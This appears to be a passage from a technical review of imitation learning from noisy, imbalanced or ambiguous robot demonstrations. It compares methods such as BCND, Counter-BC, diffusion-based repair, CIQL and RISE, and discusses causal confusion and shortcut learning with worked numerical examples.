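Much of this research uses robomimic, the collection of robot recordings that Mandlekar and colleagues released with their 2021 study. For the Can task, it includes 300 recordings by two skilled, two average and two poor operators. Mandlekar and colleagues found plain cloning hard to beat on such data, provided the policy had a short memory of past steps. They also tested offline reinforcement learning algorithms, which learn from fixed recordings and their rewards. Several did well on recordings made by programs but worse than cloning on recordings made by people. Operator skill and the number of recordings mattered a great deal on the harder tasks.

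Their finding that the lowest held-out loss does not identify the best policy is a particular problem when demonstrations are flawed. Most of the methods below have a setting that controls how far the policy may depart from the demonstrations. Held-out demonstrations contain the same kinds of error as the training set, so choosing the setting by held-out loss favours a policy that reproduces those errors. The alternative is to choose it by rollouts, which take robot time.

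### Favouring consistent actions

Sagheb and Losey (2025), in *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, write several cloning methods as versions of one loss:

Σ₍ₛ,ₐ₎ Σₐ′ −R(s, a′) · log π(a′|s).

The first sum runs over the recorded pairs of state and action. The second runs over a set C(s, a) of actions the demonstrator might have meant. R is a weight between 0 and 1. In plain cloning, C contains only the recorded action and R is always 1.

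BCND (behavioural cloning from noisy demonstrations), which Sasaki and Yamashina introduced in 2020, trains in rounds. It keeps C as the recorded action alone, but sets R to the probability that the previous round's policy gave that action. Suppose that in 100 recordings of one state, 70 go left, the correct action, and 30 go right by mistake. The first round's policy copies the recordings, so it goes left with probability 0.70. In the second round, the left turns have a total weight of 70 × 0.70 = 49 and the right turns 30 × 0.30 = 9, so the probability of going left rises to 49/58, or 0.84. The next two rounds raise it to 0.93 and 0.97. After k rounds, the odds of going left are (7/3)ᵏ to 1.

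In the same example, held-out loss is lower for the worse policy. On new recordings with the same 70:30 split, the first policy has an average log loss of 0.61 and the fourth has 1.05, although the fourth makes far fewer mistakes. The method also amplifies a mistake that most of the recordings share. If 60 of the 100 recordings contain the wrong turn, the policy makes that turn 84% of the time after four rounds.

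Sagheb and Losey's own method, Counter-BC, enlarges C to include every action within a distance Δ of the recorded one. R is then the policy's own probability for each action, rescaled to sum to 1 over C. With these choices, the loss for one recorded pair simplifies to

entropy of the policy within C − log(probability the policy gives to C as a whole).

The first term is small when the policy concentrates on one action, and the second is small when that action is close to the recorded one. Suppose three recorded steering actions from nearly the same state are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and Δ is 0.25. Any action between 0.25 and 0.35 is within Δ of all three, so a policy that always steers by 0.3 has almost no loss. Plain cloning with a probabilistic policy would also learn the spread of the recorded actions.

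Sagheb and Losey tested Counter-BC on crossing an intersection, balancing a pole on a cart, driving a simulated racing car from images, and the robomimic Can recordings. Twenty people supplied demonstrations for the first three tasks, and simulated demonstrators supplied additional ones with controlled noise. All the methods did about equally well without noise. As noise increased, they all got worse, but Counter-BC declined least. BCND sometimes did better than Counter-BC when the simulated demonstrator usually acted perfectly and otherwise acted at random. Such demonstrations suit BCND because the most common action is the right one.

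The same 20 people also taught a real robot arm to play air hockey, each controlling it for two minutes. The researchers trained on between 200 and 3,200 state-action pairs, with ten runs at each size. Averaged over all sizes, Counter-BC hit the puck significantly more often than plain cloning or BCND. It also beat ILEED, a method that estimates each teacher's expertise, but that comparison is weak because ILEED was run without the labels it normally uses to identify who made each recording.

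The main difficulty is choosing Δ. When Δ is zero, Counter-BC is the same as plain cloning. When Δ is much larger than the errors, the policy becomes too simple and can do worse than plain cloning. A larger Δ also does not correct systematic error. If every operator steers 0.1 too far left, a large enough Δ permits the intended action, but the loss does not favour it over the recorded one.

### Repairing corrupted recordings

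Chen, Yong and Sun (2025), in *Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning with Diffusion Models*, try to correct the recordings before training. Their method works on individual steps:

1. Compress every state and every action into a few numbers with an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input.
2. Score how isolated each one is compared with its nearest neighbours. Label the half with the lowest scores clean and the other half noisy, separately for states and actions.
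3. Take the pairs in which both parts are clean, and train two diffusion models on them. One reconstructs a state from its action, and the other reconstructs an action from its state.
4. Where only one part of a pair is noisy, estimate how much noise it contains. Leave it alone if the estimate is low, and otherwise repair it using the clean part.
5. Discard pairs in which both parts are noisy, and train a policy on the rest.

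In most of the experiments, Chen and colleagues added Gaussian noise to a random 20% of states and, independently, 20% of actions. They used 40% for a block-rotation task with a robot hand. The original demonstrations came from policies trained by reinforcement learning.

| Task | One cloned policy | Five cloned policies combined | BCND, five policies | Repair, one policy | Repair, five policies |
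|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up an object | 44% | 51% | 53% | 91% | 92% |
| Push an object | 68% | 72% | 71% | 80% | 82% |
| Rotate a block | 46% | 51% | 55% | 52% | 55% |
| Walk (total reward) | 4,457 | 5,171 | 5,145 | 5,066 | 6,168 |

Repair helped a lot on one task and modestly on the others. Most of BCND's advantage over a single cloned policy came from combining five policies, since combining five ordinary clones worked nearly as well on three of the four tasks.

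The type of noise mattered as much as the method. On the picking task, repair raised success from 54% to 87% when the noise had more extreme values than a bell curve. When the noise was spread evenly over a range, repair reached 72%, compared with 75% for plain cloning. The detector in step 2 finds few corrupted points when errors are evenly spread, because those points are not isolated.

When Chen and colleagues also added a constant offset of 0.4 to the corrupted values, plain cloning fell to 9% with bell-curve noise, and repair raised it to 76%. They compare this offset to systematic sensor drift, but it affected only a random fifth of the values. A sensor that is always off by 0.4 would produce no outliers, and the method would have nothing correct to learn from.

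More flexible policies were more sensitive to the noise. A diffusion policy trained on the noisy picking data succeeded 26% of the time, compared with 44% for plain cloning, but repairing the data raised its success rate to 97%. A model that can represent several different actions in the same state can also learn the corrupted ones, which is a reason for caution about moving to a more powerful policy before dealing with the noise.

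Repairing the data can also make performance worse. On the walking task, a version that assumed the same amount of noise in every flagged value scored 2,703, compared with 4,457 when the data was left unrepaired. The method is designed for values that changed after a good decision, such as a faulty sensor reading, and Chen and colleagues do not attempt to correct demonstrations in which an operator accurately carries out a poor plan.

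### Weighting a large imperfect set with a small clean one

If a team trusts only 10 of its 100 demonstrations, cloning just those 10 wastes whatever is good in the other 90, while cloning all 100 copies the errors. Li, Xu and colleagues (2023) prove in *Imitation Learning from Imperfection* that cloning the pooled set can do worse than cloning the clean set alone. They use importance weights to make the pooled data count as if it had come from the good demonstrator.

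Let d_E(s, a) be how often the good demonstrator produces a pair of state and action, and d_U(s, a) how often that pair occurs in the pooled data. The loss to minimise is

Σ d_E(s, a) · [−log π(a|s)].

Multiplying and dividing each term by d_U gives

Σ d_U(s, a) · [d_E(s, a) / d_U(s, a)] · [−log π(a|s)].

The training objective is the ordinary cloning loss on the pooled data, with each state-action pair's loss multiplied by w = d_E/d_U, where d_E is the pair's probability under the good demonstrator and d_U is its probability in the pooled data. This weighting is valid as long as everything the good demonstrator does also occurs in the pooled data, a condition met because the pool includes the clean set.

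Neither frequency is known, but a classifier can estimate their ratio. Let c(s, a) be its estimated probability that a pair came from the clean set rather than the pool, with both sources counted equally. Training minimises

−Σ [d_E · log c + d_U · log(1 − c)].

Setting the derivative for each pair to zero gives d_E/c = d_U/(1 − c), so c = d_E/(d_E + d_U) and

w = c / (1 − c).

In this example, the arm should always move towards the can. The trusted recordings all have the can on the left, and most of the others contain the wrong movement. For simplicity, each recording contains one decision.

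| Situation and movement | Clean set | Imperfect set | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can on left, arm moves towards it | 10 | 16 | 26 |
| Can on left, arm moves away | 0 | 24 | 24 |
| Can on right, arm moves towards it | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Can on right, arm moves away | 0 | 30 | 30 |

A policy cloned from the clean set learns nothing about cans on the right, and one cloned from the pool moves towards them only 40% of the time. Suppose the classifier's only input is whether the arm moves towards the can. It does in all of the clean recordings and 46% of the pool, so c is 1/1.46 = 0.685 and w is 0.685/0.315 = 2.17 for movements towards the can. Movements away from it get a weight of zero. For cans on the right, this leaves the 20 good recordings to train on, so the policy always moves towards the can, even though good behaviour was in the minority.

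The result depends on which features the classifier uses. If it also uses the can's position, it gives every recording with the can on the right a weight of zero, because none of them resembles the clean set. The 26 good recordings on the left get a weight of 3.85 each, and the policy learns exactly what it would have learned from the 10 clean ones. Importance weighting therefore helps only when the classifier relies on a sign of good behaviour that carries over to new situations, so a powerful classifier that memorises the clean set provides no benefit.

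### Weights from the direction of movement

*Aligning Human Intent from Imperfect Demonstrations with Confidence-based Inverse soft-Q Learning* (Bu, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the same kind of weight without a clean set. Let q(s, a) be the probability that a recorded step is good, and α the average of q over all the data. By Bayes' rule, the frequency of a state-action pair among good steps is its frequency in the data multiplied by q/α. In the can example, q is 1 for movements towards the can and α is 0.46, so the weight is again 2.17.

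They calculate the confidence q for each step from the angle between the gripper's movement and a straight line to the target. The confidence is close to 1 at an angle of zero, 0.5 at half of a chosen limit, and close to 0 at the limit. Limits between 20° and 60° worked best.

Their method, CIQL, then uses these scores in IQ-Learn, an algorithm that learns a policy and an implied reward together through practice in a simulator. One version filters out low-confidence steps so that they contribute nothing to the reward, and another penalises them so that the policy learns to avoid them. The researchers sorted human recordings of a simulated grasping task by duration and trained on 30 at a time.

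| Recordings | IQ-Learn | IQ-Learn with bad steps removed | CIQL with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 fast | 67% | 86% | 87% |
| 30 slow | 38% | 52% | 72% |
| 30 fast and slow, mixed | 28% | 51% | 92% |

The filtering version of CIQL reached 82% on the mixed set. Across all the data combinations, the penalising version averaged about 10 percentage points more than the filtering version. But penalties are riskier when the scores are wrong. With a limit of only 10°, the method treated some good steps as noise, and the penalties hurt performance.

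Bu and colleagues call the confidence scores free because they need no human labels, but somebody still has to know the target's position and that a straight path is best. A correct detour around an obstacle would score as a mistake. In a block-stacking task, where the scores applied only to the straight approach, grasping success rose from 33% to 66%, and success on the whole task rose from 1.5% to only 7.5%.

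### Learning a reward from rankings and curiosity

A policy can outperform its demonstrators if the recordings reveal what they were trying to achieve. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2020), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, introduced a method called D-REX that gets this information from deliberately worsened behaviour:

1. Clone the demonstrations.
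2. Run the cloned policy with increasing amounts of random action.
3. Rank the rollouts by noise, on the assumption that less noise means better behaviour.
4. Train a reward function so that each rollout scores higher than noisier ones.
5. Train a new policy by reinforcement learning to maximise that reward.

In step 4, the probability that rollout i ranks above rollout j is exp(Rᵢ)/(exp(Rᵢ) + exp(Rⱼ)), where R is a rollout's total learned reward. If Rᵢ is 3 and Rⱼ is 1, the probability is 0.88. The learned reward can extrapolate the trend from bad to mediocre behaviour to behaviour that appears in no recording.

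Systematic error breaks the assumption in step 3. If every operator pinches the can by its rim, the clone does so most reliably without added noise, so the learned reward is likely to favour rim grips. Human preferences can correct this. *Limited Preference Aided Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations* (Cao, Luo and colleagues, 2024) describes PAIL, in which people compare a limited number of recordings. The method learns a reward from their choices, uses it to weight the demonstrations, and adds the learner's own best attempts to the data. People can prefer a firm grip even if it is rare, but the data must contain some examples of one.

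Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2025) combine imitation with exploration in *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations*. Their method, ILDE, uses reinforcement learning to train a policy on the sum of three rewards. The first rewards behaviour that a classifier cannot distinguish from the demonstrations. The second, a form of curiosity, rewards reaching situations that a model trained on the demonstrations predicts badly. The third rewards visiting states unlike others the policy has reached recently.

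Zhao and colleagues tested ILDE on six Atari games, using the first tenth of a demonstrator's first life, which is about 70 steps in BeamRider. After 50 million steps of practice in each game, ILDE outscored the demonstrator in all six. They tested noisy demonstrations only on BeamRider, replacing randomly selected demonstrator actions with random ones, and did not retune the method.

| Chance of a random action at each step | ILDE's score | Share of the noise-free score |
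|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11,453 | 100% |
| 1% | 12,353 | 108% |
| 5% | 8,893 | 78% |
| 10% | 9,935 | 87% |
| 30% | 9,728 | 85% |
| 50% | 10,735 | 94% |

These scores are weak evidence that ILDE imitates well from noisy recordings, even though all of them are far above the demonstrator's 1,918. Removing the imitation reward left the noise-free score unchanged at 11,453, while removing the curiosity reward reduced it to 3,233. Noise could still affect the model behind the curiosity reward, but a model trained on 70 steps will predict most of the game badly whether or not some of those steps were random. The scores also do not fall steadily as noise increases, which suggests that differences between training runs explain much of the variation.

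Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on a match between seeking novelty and doing the task. The two match in shooting games, which reward staying alive and reaching new stages. But a robot carrying a can might well earn more curiosity reward for throwing it than for putting it in the bin. ILDE's advantage was much smaller on simulated robot control, where it scored 998 on a walking task, compared with 997 for a method using only the curiosity reward.

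### Offline reinforcement learning on failed and aimless recordings

Some recordings are useless as demonstrations but still show how the world responds to actions. For example, a recording of someone aimlessly pushing an object around a table may show how to move it from an awkward corner to a place where a good demonstration starts. *Using Non-Expert Data to Robustify Imitation Learning via Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Scalise and colleagues, 2025) uses such recordings in a method called RISE.

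One method gives every step in a good demonstration a reward of 1 and every other step a reward of 0. A network learns Q(s, a), the total future reward expected after taking action a in state s, with each step of delay multiplying a reward by 0.99. Staying in the good demonstrations indefinitely would be worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. A state 10 steps away from them is worth about 90 and one 50 steps away about 61, so actions that lead back sooner have higher values. To act, the system samples 64 actions from a policy trained by behavior cloning on all the data and takes the one with the highest value.

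This requires joining parts of different recordings, but in a continuous world two recordings almost never pass through exactly the same state. The cloned policy also tends to produce only actions close to those recorded in its current state. Huang and colleagues widen this range by penalising large network weights, which makes the policy treat similar states more alike, and by copying actions between states whose camera images look similar.

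In the table, "aimless" recordings show objects being moved around without doing the task. The last two rows are from a real robot.

| Task and additional data | Good + other recordings | Clone good only | Clone all | RISE without widening | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nut onto peg, aimless | 200 + 224 | 19% | 0% | 20% | 51% |
| Block assembly, aimless | 200 + 199 | 15% | 2% | 16% | 71% |
| Threading a needle, aimless | 200 + 200 | 17% | 0% | 10% | 23% |
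| Nut onto peg, novice attempts | 20 + 80 | 8% | 34% | 41% | 56% |
| Mug into drawer, partial attempts | 20 + 85 | 31% | 33% | 37% | 41% |
| Lampshade onto stand, aimless | 225 + 276 | 17.5% | 45% | 10% | 82.5% |
| Table leg into hole, failed attempts | 50 + 150 | 25% | 0% | 0% | 50% |

Whether flawed data helps ordinary cloning depends on the flaw. Clumsy novice recordings of the nut task raised success from 8% to 34%, but failed attempts to insert the table leg reduced success from 25% to zero. Aimless data severely hurt cloning in all the simulated tasks, although it helped with the real lampshade.

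RISE did better than cloning on every task, but two other offline reinforcement learning methods, SQIL and CQL, failed every trial on the real robot. The widening step accounted for most of the improvement with aimless data and less of it with partial attempts. Among the table's tasks with aimless data, the step helped least on threading, where it raised success from 10% to 23%. This may be because threading needs precise movements, and copying actions from similar-looking states can easily make them less precise.

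The method also requires someone to say which recordings are good, and Huang and colleagues had to tune the similarity threshold separately for each task. Once a policy exists, its own rollouts can supply more data. On the lampshade task, sorting rollouts into successes and failures and retraining raised the success rate from 20% to 55%, then to 60% after a second round.

### Pretrained robot policies

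Fine-tuning a large pretrained robot model can reduce the number of demonstrations a new task needs, but there is less reason to think it makes poor demonstrations harmless. In Sojib and colleagues' microwave test with π0.5, dropping 40% of each older adult's recordings more than doubled average success. If pretraining had made the model robust to poor demonstrations, removing those recordings should have made little difference.

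That study does not show how much the fumbles reduced performance, because it had no matching set of demonstrations from skilled operators. It also does not show whether the methods above would help a pretrained model. Sagheb and Losey's policies, for example, had two hidden layers of 256 units each. A large model might provide better features for telling good steps from bad, but it could also memorise a small clean set, which would remove the benefit of importance weighting.

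### Comparing the methods

The table gives one result for each method with usable figures. The share retained is the score with flawed data divided by the score with clean data. For IQ-Learn and CIQL, the fast recordings serve as the clean data.

| Method and task | Extra inputs | Demonstrations | Noise | Clean score | Noisy score | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning, picking | None | 303 | Bell curve, 20% of states and of actions | Not reported | 44% | Unknown |
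| BCND (five policies), picking | None | 303 | Same | Not reported | 53% | Unknown |
| Diffusion repair, picking | None | 303 | Same | Not reported | 91% | Unknown |
| Counter-BC, driving and balancing | A chosen Δ | 400 state-action pairs | Even spread, up to the largest action | Similar to cloning | Above cloning | Reported only as curves |
| IQ-Learn, grasping | Simulator | 30 | Slow human operators | 67% | 38% | 57% |
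| CIQL with penalties, grasping | Simulator, target position | 30 | Slow human operators | 87% | 72% | 83% |
| ILDE, BeamRider | Simulator | About 70 steps | Random action at 50% of steps | 11,453 | 10,735 | 94% |
| RISE, nut onto peg | Labels for good recordings | 20 good, 80 poor | Novice operator | No test with 100 good recordings | 56% | Unknown |

The 94% for ILDE does not mean that it tolerates bad demonstrations better than CIQL, because the two methods were measured differently. ILDE was measured by a game score, which can exceed the demonstrator's, and CIQL by a success rate, which cannot exceed 100%. The demonstrations also had different flaws, with random actions in BeamRider for ILDE and slow, wandering approaches to an object for CIQL. The share retained is also a limited measure, because a method that ignored the demonstrations completely would retain 100%.

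Methods can be ranked only if they were compared on the same data. On Chen and colleagues' picking task, repair clearly beat BCND, which did about as well as combining five ordinary clones. On Bu and colleagues' slow recordings, penalising bad steps beat removing them. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, RISE beat cloning all the data by more than 20 points on most tasks. None of these experiments compares diffusion repair, Counter-BC, CIQL and RISE with one another, so those four cannot be ranked.

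Two separate groups compared BCND with their own methods. It beat a single cloned policy on all four of Chen and colleagues' tasks, and sometimes beat Counter-BC when the demonstrator made occasional random errors. Neither group stood to gain from BCND doing well, so the evidence that it helps with such errors is fairly credible. An ensemble of ordinary cloned policies is simpler and still worth trying first.

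### When good behaviour is not the majority

BCND assumes that the right action is the most common one in each state, and diffusion repair assumes that at least half of the values are clean. Chen and colleagues tested their assumption by varying the share of values the filter labels clean.

| Share labelled clean | Success on the picking task |
|---|---|
| 90% | 54% |
| 80% | 71% |
| 70% | 85% |
| 60% | 88% |
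| 50% | 91% |
| 40% | 33% |
| 30% | 3% |

They interpret the peak at 50% as support for assuming that most of the data is clean. But 80% of the values in this experiment were clean, so a filter that ranked them accurately should have done best near 80%. A stricter cut-off probably worked better because the ranking was imperfect. Results collapse below 50% because the repair models have too little to learn from. At 40%, only about 16% of pairs would have both parts labelled clean if the labels were independent. The highest noise level tested was 40%, so the experiments do not cover cases where most of the data is bad.

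Real datasets can break the assumption. In one from Mandlekar and colleagues, half of the recordings showed a can being placed and half showed one being thrown. The frequencies don't indicate which behaviour is right, and BCND would magnify any accidental imbalance. If 52 of 100 recordings showed a throw at the deciding moment, 20 rounds of the weighting described earlier would raise the chance of throwing to 83%.

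With a clean subset, most of the demonstrations don't have to be good, but the policy can learn errors from the subset. If one of the 10 trusted recordings in the earlier example had shown movement away from the can, the classifier that uses only direction would give weights of 0.9/0.45 = 2 for moving towards the can and 0.1/0.55 = 0.18 for moving away. The policy would then move away from a can on the right about 12% of the time. RISE has a similar weakness, because it gives a mistake in a good demonstration the same reward as a correct step.

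A person can check ten recordings thoroughly, and should check both whether each one shows the intended behaviour and whether together they reveal what makes it good. If all ten show an object being carried perfectly to a bin on the left, a classifier cannot learn from them whether moving towards the bin or moving left is the sign of a good demonstration.

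## When few demonstrations fit more than one goal

Recordings in which the bin is always on the left fit at least two goals, putting the can in the bin and moving the can to the left. None of the recordings is faulty, so removing bad ones will not help. A policy that learned to move the can left would also predict held-out recordings from the same room perfectly.

### How often the recordings miss the difference

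Suppose two goals recommend different actions in a share d of situations, and each demonstration samples one situation at random. The chance that all n demonstrations miss the difference is (1 − d)ⁿ. For d = 2%:

| Demonstrations | Chance that none tells the goals apart |
|---|---|
| 10 | 82% |
| 50 | 36% |
| 150 | 5% |
| 300 | 0.2% |

Reducing this chance to 5% takes about 3/d demonstrations, or 300 if the goals differ in 1% of situations. If the bin never moved during recording, d is zero and no number of demonstrations is enough. Longer recordings don't help either, because the bin stays in one place throughout an episode.

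As long as the policy faces the same mix of situations as the demonstrator, the wrong goal causes failure in at most 2% of episodes. This is consistent with the earlier regret bounds, which assume that the mix stays the same. In a new room where the bin is on the right half the time, the failure rate rises to 50%. Even a 2% failure rate can be serious if the rare situations are important, such as when a person is standing in the robot's path.

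Noise weakens the evidence from the few telling demonstrations. Without noise, one telling demonstration rules out the wrong goal. If there are two possible actions and a share η of demonstrations record the wrong one, a telling demonstration favours one goal over the other by odds of only (1 − η)/η to 1. If training starts with a preference of 100 to 1 for the wrong goal, perhaps because moving left is simpler than finding a bin, it can take several telling demonstrations to overturn that preference. In the table, the lead is the number of telling demonstrations that favour the right goal minus the number that favour the wrong one.

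| Wrong labels (η) | Odds from one telling demonstration | Lead needed | Average number of demonstrations to reach it (d = 2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Decisive | 1 | 50 |
| 5% | 19 to 1 | 2 | 111 |
| 20% | 4 to 1 | 4 | 333 |
| 30% | 7 to 3 | 6 | 750 |

Neural networks do not keep explicit odds, but training can still treat a handful of exceptions as errors. With 150 demonstrations and 5% wrong labels, about three demonstrations show which goal is right, and seven or eight are mislabeled. BCND could make this worse because it reduces the weight of actions to which the current policy assigns low probability. If the policy has learned to move left, these include the actions in the demonstrations that show which goal is right.

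### Changing one aspect of a task at a time

MAGICAL is a set of eight simulated tasks in which a robot moves around a flat workspace, usually pushing coloured blocks. In *The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation*, Toyer, Shah and colleagues (2020) trained each policy on ten demonstrations of a task, all recorded from the same starting arrangement. They then tested it on arrangements that differed in one respect, such as the colour of the blocks. A policy scores 1 if it matches a perfect demonstrator and 0 if it does nothing. The table also includes GAIL, which trains a policy in the simulator until a classifier cannot distinguish its behaviour from the demonstrator's.

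| Test arrangement | Behaviour cloning | GAIL |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in the demonstrations | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Positions shifted by up to 5% | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Positions random | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Colours changed | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| Shapes changed | 0.52 | 0.60 |

In one task, the robot had to push out the block whose colour did not match the region around it. Instead, the policies drove the robot along much the same forward arc wherever it started. That arc fits all ten demonstrations, and more demonstrations from the same start would not have ruled it out.

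When the colours changed, some policies moved in the wrong direction, but others froze. Freezing is a competence failure, so the low scores do not always mean a policy had learned a different goal.

The usual remedies for overfitting helped mainly with small changes. Randomly altering the training images, for example by shifting and rotating them, raised cloning's score on slightly shifted positions from 0.37 to 0.56, but its score on random positions only from 0.12 to 0.14. Training on all eight tasks together left the score for random positions unchanged and lowered the score for changed colours from 0.39 to 0.30. Toyer and colleagues chose starting arrangements from which a person could work out the goal, but people do this partly with background knowledge that a network trained from scratch on ten demonstrations lacks.

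### Mistaking an effect for a cause

A policy can also learn the wrong rule because its inputs reveal what the demonstrator is already doing. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a camera that sees both the road and a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. The rule "brake when the light is on" fits the recordings almost perfectly. But once the policy is driving, even if nothing else has changed, the light stays off until the policy brakes, so the policy never starts braking.

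Experiments on two control tasks and three Atari games compared policies whose input included the previous action with policies whose input did not. The networks and demonstrations were otherwise identical. In the games, the previous action appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. Policies given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or failed completely. In Pong, they predicted held-out demonstrations better but scored worse when playing.

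De Haan and colleagues also reproduce results from Wang and colleagues, who trained policies to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. One policy received the car's recent path as an extra input.

| | With recent path | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out driving (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

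The collision counts varied widely, but all three driving measures favoured the policy with less information.

### Copying the previous action

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, trace many such failures to the shortcut of repeating the previous action. The car that never leaves a red light is one example. If the driver brakes for 50 steps and then accelerates for 50, a policy that copies the previous action is right at 98 of the 99 steps that have one. It is wrong only at the switch from braking to accelerating, which every recording contains but which is always outnumbered by steps that repeat the previous action. The policy therefore fails in a situation the demonstrations cover, before compounding error plays any part.

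To detect copying, they trained a small network to predict each action from the previous nine. In all six simulated control tasks, the cloned policy's actions were easier to predict than the demonstrator's. The network's error on the clone's actions was about 30% of its error on the demonstrator's in HalfCheetah and under 3% in a humanoid task. Clones that were more predictable relative to their demonstrators tended to earn less reward. One walking robot fell because it kept its right knee extended, and some HalfCheetah policies never started to move.

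Memory is still useful in some tasks, and it helped Mandlekar and colleagues' policies on human recordings. According to Wen and colleagues, copying becomes a problem when consecutive actions are strongly correlated and the policy can easily infer past actions from its inputs. Their method keeps the history but removes some of the information about the previous action from the policy's internal features. They train a second network to predict that action from the features, and train the policy to make the prediction fail. The second network also receives the correct next action, so training doesn't push the policy to discard information that the two actions share. The method improved performance across their tasks, but the developer must know in advance that the previous action is the misleading input.

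The problem still has no general solution. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, call it "a standing hazard of imitation learning". They review fixes for stopped cars, copied actions, distracting objects and camera angles, and find that none has been shown to work on another case.

### Rare actions outweighed by common ones

Even when the demonstrations do contain the telling cases, training may give them too little weight. Parekh, Nemlekar and Losey (2025), in *Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets*, analyse a policy with a single adjustable parameter θ. If behaviour i makes up a share ρᵢ of the data and would be best served by θᵢ, cloning learns

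θ = Σᵢ ρᵢ · θᵢ.

Suppose 95% of steps head straight for the goal (θ = 0) and 5% steer around an obstacle (θ = 1). The policy learns θ = 0.05 and makes only a twentieth of the turn it needs. A neural network whose input includes the obstacle can learn both behaviours, so the result for networks is weaker. It says that the loss on behaviour i is at most the total loss divided by ρᵢ, the fraction of steps that show that behaviour. If the total loss is 0.01, the loss on the rare behaviour could be as high as 0.2, while the loss on the common one is at most about 0.011.

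In one task, a simulated arm picked up a block from the left, middle or right of a table. The balanced set had 21 demonstrations for each position. In the imbalanced sets, one position had 9 and the other two had 27 each, so the total stayed at 63. In another task, a light bulb indicated whether to open a drawer or move a slider. The balanced set had 15 demonstrations of each, and the imbalanced sets had 10 of one and 20 of the other. Over ten training runs, success on the underrepresented behaviour was significantly lower for all five imbalanced sets.

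Repeating the rare demonstrations until each behaviour had equal weight mostly restored performance, except when the block was on the right, where a switch often obstructed the arm. That position probably needed more varied demonstrations, and repeating the same nine led to overfitting. Equal weighting also assumes that someone can sort the demonstrations by behaviour and that all the behaviours are about equally hard to learn.

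An existing method, Remix, sets the weights automatically. It trains a reference policy on the original data, then gives more weight to behaviours on which the new policy's loss is high compared with the reference. This worked well on clean data, although the policy got worse at the drawer as it got better at the slider. But flawed demonstrations are also hard to fit. When a third of the 90 block-picking demonstrations were poor, Remix gave them 53% of the weight, and the policy did worse than one trained without reweighting.

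Here the remedies for noise and for ambiguity conflict. A method such as BCND gives less weight to examples that fit badly, while Remix gives them more, but a bad fit can mean either that an example is rare or that it is wrong. Parekh and colleagues propose comparing each group's loss with the lowest loss that any weighting of the data can achieve for that group. Poor demonstrations that contradict one another have a high minimum loss, so the method does not keep trying to fit them. It gave the poor demonstrations 6% of the weight and significantly improved on Remix for two of the three block positions, though not for the drawer and slider. It would probably not remove a systematic error, because such an error is easy to fit.

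### Shortcuts in general-purpose robot policies

Policies trained on very large datasets make similar mistakes. Open X-Embodiment combines more than a million robot recordings from many separate collections, most of which cover only a few tasks and camera positions. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) used a simulator to test three policies trained on this dataset. When asked to put a spoon on a towel, all three consistently reached for a Coke can instead. The spoon task came from one collection and the Coke task from another, so the policies had apparently learned to identify the collection from the scene and ignore the instruction.

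For two collections with no viewpoints or instructions in common, they measure how strongly viewpoint and instruction are linked as

4 / (C + 4),

where C is the total variety (entropy, in bits) of the viewpoints and instructions within both collections. With one viewpoint and one instruction in each, C is 0 and the link is 1, its maximum. With four equally common viewpoints and four equally common instructions in each, C is 8 and the link falls to a third. Variety alone never removes the link, because the viewpoint still identifies the collection. For that, the collections have to overlap.

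They confirmed this on a real arm with π0, a pretrained robot model. The fine-tuning data paired one instruction with camera position A and another with position B. When they swapped the pairs, the policy often followed the camera position and ignored the instruction. They then added demonstrations with a third object, recorded from both positions, so that within each view the policy had to use the instruction to select the object to pick up.

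| Fine-tuning data | Shortcut score (lower is better) | Success on swapped pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate pairs | 0.6 | 20% |
| With computer-generated images from the other viewpoint | 0.15 | 55% |
| With a third object seen from both viewpoints | 0 | 75% |

The experiment was small and a person assigned the shortcut scores, but the improvement was large. The added demonstrations did not include the swapped pairs used in the test.

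More variety in the demonstrations can also strengthen a shortcut. In a simulated experiment, Xing and colleagues increased the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own viewpoint. Success on new combinations of task and viewpoint dropped to zero, because the viewpoint alone now identified the task.

### Varying scenes instead of repeating them

The most direct remedy is to record demonstrations in more environments. In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Lin and colleagues (2024) collected over 40,000 demonstrations with hand-held grippers and ran more than 15,000 rollouts on real robots. Performance in new environments kept improving as they added environments and objects, but extra demonstrations in the same environment soon stopped helping. With 8, 16 and 32 environment-object pairs, performance levelled off at 400, 800 and 1,600 demonstrations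 respectively, or 50 per pair.

They then recorded demonstrations for two new tasks, 50 in each of 32 environments, with a different object in each environment. Four people finished the recording in an afternoon. In eight unfamiliar environments with unfamiliar objects, the policies folded towels successfully 87.5% of the time and unplugged chargers 90% of the time.

Giving each environment its own object does not repeat the mistake of giving each task its own viewpoint, because each of these policies had only one task and recognizing the room gave it no information about what to do. For a policy that follows several instructions, each instruction should appear in several rooms.

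This remedy assumes that the team will come across situations that distinguish the goals. If two goals call for different behavior in only 2% of rooms, a team that visits 32 rooms has a 52% chance of seeing none of them, even if it collects 1,600 demonstrations. A team that suspects a particular confusion can do much better by deliberately moving the bin to create those situations.

### Asking about the situations that matter

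If the learner can represent both goals, it can look for a situation in which they call for different actions and ask the demonstrator what to do there. In the example above, one question replaces an average of 50 random demonstrations if the answers are always correct. If 20% of the answers are wrong, about seven questions replace 333 demonstrations.

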